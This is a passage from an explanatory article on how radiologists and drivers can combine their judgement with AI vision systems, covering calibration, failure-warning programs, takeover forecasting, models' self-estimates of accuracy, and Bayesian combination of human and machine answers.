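They also summarise three earlier experiments on the order itself, all with non-experts. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who answered before seeing the advice relied less on it when it was wrong. Green and Chen found that answering first slightly improved people's predictions. Fogliato and other colleagues found neither anchoring nor any difference in performance. The evidence that answering first protects people from wrong advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves their final answers.

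Reading the image before seeing the machine's answer suits radiologists, especially those who read well unaided. If a radiologist reads poorly unaided, most of her disagreements with the machine will come from her own errors, and she will reject good advice by sticking to her first answer. A driver can't pause the car while she decides. The closest she can come is to choose where she would start braking and take over if the car hasn't slowed by that point.

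### Confidence scores and calibration

Many vision systems attach a confidence score, such as the softmax shares described earlier, to each answer. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that answers scored at 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time. Subtracting a calibrated score from one gives the chance of error, which a user can put straight into the threshold formula.

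The confidence scores that users see are often not calibrated for the cases they meet. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, the AI marked findings that it scored at 60 per cent or more, but only 52 per cent of these were present, meaning that at least half of an expert panel had seen them. The researchers had deliberately chosen X-rays on which radiologists disagreed, so the scores might have been more accurate on ordinary X-rays. The researchers had also told participants that the scores might not be real probabilities.

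To help a user choose which answers to check, a machine's confidence scores must also tend to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A machine that is right 95 per cent of the time and gives every answer a score of 95 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but its wrong answers get the same score as its right ones.

When a classifier's confidence scores track its accuracy, people can give a good second opinion on the low-scoring images. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* compared 13 classifiers that were 84 to 90 per cent accurate with people who were 82 to 83 per cent accurate. For each drop of 10 percentage points in a classifier's confidence, its accuracy fell by about 10 points, while people's accuracy fell by only about one. People were therefore more accurate than the classifiers on the lowest-scoring images,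 despite being less accurate overall. A radiology department could send low-scoring images to a second reader.

Scores of this kind can fail completely for missed objects, which may have no score. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested whether the highest score in each scene could indicate that a detector had found everything. The highest score did worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more objects with high scores.

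### Automatic warnings of missed objects

Researchers have therefore trained separate programs to predict when a detector will miss something. Yatbaz and colleagues built one for a detector that uses a laser scanner. Their program takes statistics from the detector's internal layers over about a second and a half. It estimates whether the detector has missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. In the test data, the detector had missed at least one such road user in 15 per cent of scenes.

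| Failing scenes that trigger a warning | Good scenes that trigger a warning | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and the 15 per cent base rate. At the most sensitive setting, the share of warnings that are correct is only slightly above that base rate. Given one failing scene and one good one, the program rates the failing one as riskier about 70 per cent of the time, which is worse than the hypothetical user with a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would do. Yatbaz and colleagues present the program as a lightweight extra signal, not as a standalone safety system.

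Yang and colleagues report much better results for a network that marks where a camera-based detector has missed a car. It found 88 per cent of the missed cars, and 82 per cent of its marks were right. But the main test used only images in which the detector had missed at least one car, so it didn't count false alarms on images in which the detector had missed none. The detector had also learned from everyday photographs, while the network checking it had learned from driving images, so some of that network's success may come from being better at finding cars on roads.

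The program by Zimmermann and colleagues rejects an image as unsafe if YOLOv8's internal features don't match those of a second, general-purpose network. They set it to reject 5 per cent of the ordinary photographs in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. YOLOv8 had found 84.5 per cent of the people in the photographs the program accepted, compared with 64.3 per cent in all the photographs. In rain, snow or fog, the figure rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. The program does not find the people YOLOv8 missed, so someone still has to deal with the rejected images. These may include many crowded scenes, since a detector has more chances to miss someone in a crowd.

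### Forecasting takeovers

A driver needs a warning early enough to act on it. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) describes a program that predicts a driving model's failures two seconds ahead. The researchers calculated how many failures would be avoided if a person drove whenever the program predicted one, and found a clear improvement when people drove a quarter of the time.

Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues extended the forecast to seven seconds in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020). They trained a network on recordings from BMW research cars to predict disengagements, in which the driver or the car's safety measures ended automated driving. The network used only the car's state and the number of objects the car had detected, and it was right more than 80 per cent of the time. A later version (*Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous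 Driving Using Late Fusion*, 2022) also used camera images, which helped it recognise difficult scenes, such as crowded junctions, several seconds in advance. It was right more than 85 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent.

Seven seconds is usually enough for a takeover, but a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent is far too high for ordinary driving. If a car needs one takeover an hour and the program makes a forecast every ten seconds, about 72 of its 360 forecasts each hour would be false alarms. With so many needless warnings for each useful one, the driver would soon stop taking them seriously.

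*AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, TUM's statement on the work, reports that the researchers analysed about 2,500 situations in which the driver had to intervene, and that the program can recognise only the kinds of situation it has seen before. It would therefore give no warning of a new kind of failure, which is also the kind the driver is least likely to expect. The program also learns to predict takeovers whether or not they were necessary.

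Forecasts of when ordinary drivers will take over have done badly. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected recordings from people driving their own cars and used 162 hours of them, containing 1,793 takeovers, to test forecasts up to three seconds ahead. A program that had the driver's pedal and steering signals and was allowed one false alarm an hour caught 28 per cent of takeovers, often by recognising one that had already begun. When the researchers removed those signals and cut off the recording at least a second before the driver acted, no program caught more than 2 per cent. Longer recordings and more complex programs did not help much.

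The results from BMW's cars and from ordinary drivers may be compatible, because the test on ordinary drivers allowed far fewer false alarms. Drivers also take over for reasons other than machine errors, such as leaving a motorway or being in a hurry, and the road and the car's behaviour may give no sign of this beforehand. Failed forecasts of takeovers therefore don't prove that machine errors are unpredictable.

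A driver whose warning system predicts failures only weakly must either put up with many false alarms or miss most failures. A radiologist can make better use of such a warning, because each false alarm requires a second look rather than a sudden takeover.

### Asking models about their own weaknesses

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can also give written predictions of their own accuracy. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked 27 models with downloadable weights and six proprietary ones to predict their accuracy on various kinds of visual task, then tested them on 12,855 questions.

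Of the 26 downloadable models that answered in the required format, 23 overestimated their accuracy. On average, the 26 predicted 84 per cent and reached 72. The strongest proprietary models underestimated their accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18. A user who relied on these predictions would trust most downloadable models too much and some of the best models too little.

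The models were also bad at predicting which tasks they would do badly on, which matters more for deciding when to intervene. Given two kinds of task, the downloadable models correctly predicted which one they would do worse on in 52 per cent of cases, barely better than chance. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted that its average accuracy would be 86 per cent, and it was 87. But it also predicted that it would do worst at finding small details in high-resolution images, which was one of its best tasks.

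Other models' average accuracy correctly predicted which task was harder in 94 per cent of cases, because most tasks that are hard for one model are hard for all. Someone deciding when to avoid a model would therefore learn more from published tests of similar models than from asking the model itself.

The probabilities that a model assigns to its own answers were more informative. Averaged over just five questions of each kind, they gave some indication of where a model was weaker than other models, even without the correct answers. The confidence that models stated in words after answering gave little indication of this. A product designer would therefore do better to show users a score based on the answer probabilities than to show them the model's stated confidence.

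### Combining confidence by formula

Readers tend to ignore the machine if they answer first and to follow its mistakes if they see its answer at once. A formula can weigh the reader's answer against the machine's, so that the reader doesn't have to. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) tested one in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, using 4,800 distorted pictures of 16 kinds of object. They had 145 people label the pictures and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five classifiers scored every picture on each of the 16 labels.

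In the model, a person and a classifier each have a hidden score for every label, and the correct label's score is higher on average. The model uses pictures with known labels to estimate how well each of them separates correct from incorrect labels, what a "high" or "low" confidence rating means, and how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated. It then computes the most probable label for a new picture from their answers and confidence ratings.

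In a simpler case with two labels, a person says with medium confidence that a picture shows a cat. Past answers of this kind were right 70 per cent of the time, so the odds in favour of "cat" are 7 to 3. A calibrated classifier gives "dog" 80 per cent, so its odds for "cat" are 1 to 4. If cats and dogs are equally common and the errors are unrelated, multiplying the odds gives 7 to 12, or a 37 per cent chance of a cat, so the answer should be "dog". If the person had been highly confident, and such answers had been right 95 per cent of the time, the chance of a cat would be 83 per cent and her answer should stand.

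Correlated errors make agreement less convincing. For two equally accurate judges, the two-label version of the model gives

combined log odds = (first log odds + second log odds) / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their scores. If both are 80 per cent sure of "cat", the combined chance is 94 per cent when ρ is zero, 88 per cent when it is 0.4 and 84 per cent when it is 0.7. Steyvers and colleagues found correlations of about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. A person and a machine are therefore usually a better pair than two people or two machines of similar accuracy.

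The confidence ratings also matter. The table shows the average accuracy of a person and a classifier combined, without the model's additional correction for errors on particular labels.

| Information used | Least distorted pictures | Most distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Labels and human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Labels and machine confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
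| Labels and both | 92.7% | 72.2% |

A person paired with a machine does better than two people or two machines only if the person and the machine are about equally accurate. For a person who is right 80 per cent of the time when choosing between two labels, the formula from Steyvers and colleagues, with correlations close to those they estimated, puts the mixed pair ahead if the machine is right between about 75 and 88 per cent of the time. Two such people do best if the machine is less accurate than that, and two machines do best if it is more accurate. The range widens if the person's and the machine's scores are less correlated.

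If a user's confidence is a poor predictor of whether she is right, the model learns to give it little weight, so an unreliable suspicion does much less harm than if she acted on it directly. But the model needs many cases with known answers, and someone must refit it when the software or the mix of patients changes. The researchers also combined the answers afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether people would accept being overruled by a formula.

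The method could suit radiologists, who can record a confidence rating before they see the software's answer. It produces a probability of cancer, which a clinic can compare directly with its threshold for recalling a woman. A driver can't rate her confidence several times a minute, and each rating would come too late to be useful because the car would have moved on.

### When people and machines make the same errors

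People can foresee some errors because they would make the same ones, but these are the errors they are least able to correct. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, classifiers were less accurate on images that people took longer to label or disagreed about, so a user's own difficulty with an image is a warning sign that the classifier may be wrong. People, however, did almost as well on images that were hard for classifiers as on the rest.

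Suppose a machine makes 100 errors, half on images that people find hard and half on images they find easy. A user labels 50 per cent of the hard images correctly and 95 per cent of the easy ones. If she judges by how hard she finds each image, she might suspect 40 of the errors on hard images and 10 of those on easy ones, and would correct about 30. A confidence score that flagged 10 of the errors on hard images and 40 of those on easy ones would have the same hit rate, but she would correct 43. Her own suspicions would also do more harm when they were false, because she would replace many correct answers on hard images with wrong ones.

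If a vision system were more like its users, they would foresee its errors more easily but find them harder to correct. Steyvers and colleagues recommend making an AI's errors as independent of human errors as possible. That improves the combined answer of person and machine, but it makes a user's difficulty with an image a worse guide to whether the machine will fail on it. She would then depend more on confidence scores or on reading every image herself.

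When a user and the machine both have trouble seeing something, the user can still act if her response doesn't require her to see better than the machine. A driver who can't make out what is ahead in fog can slow down without knowing whether the car has missed something. A radiologist who finds a mammogram hard to read can order an ultrasound, which may show what neither she nor the software could see on the X-ray.
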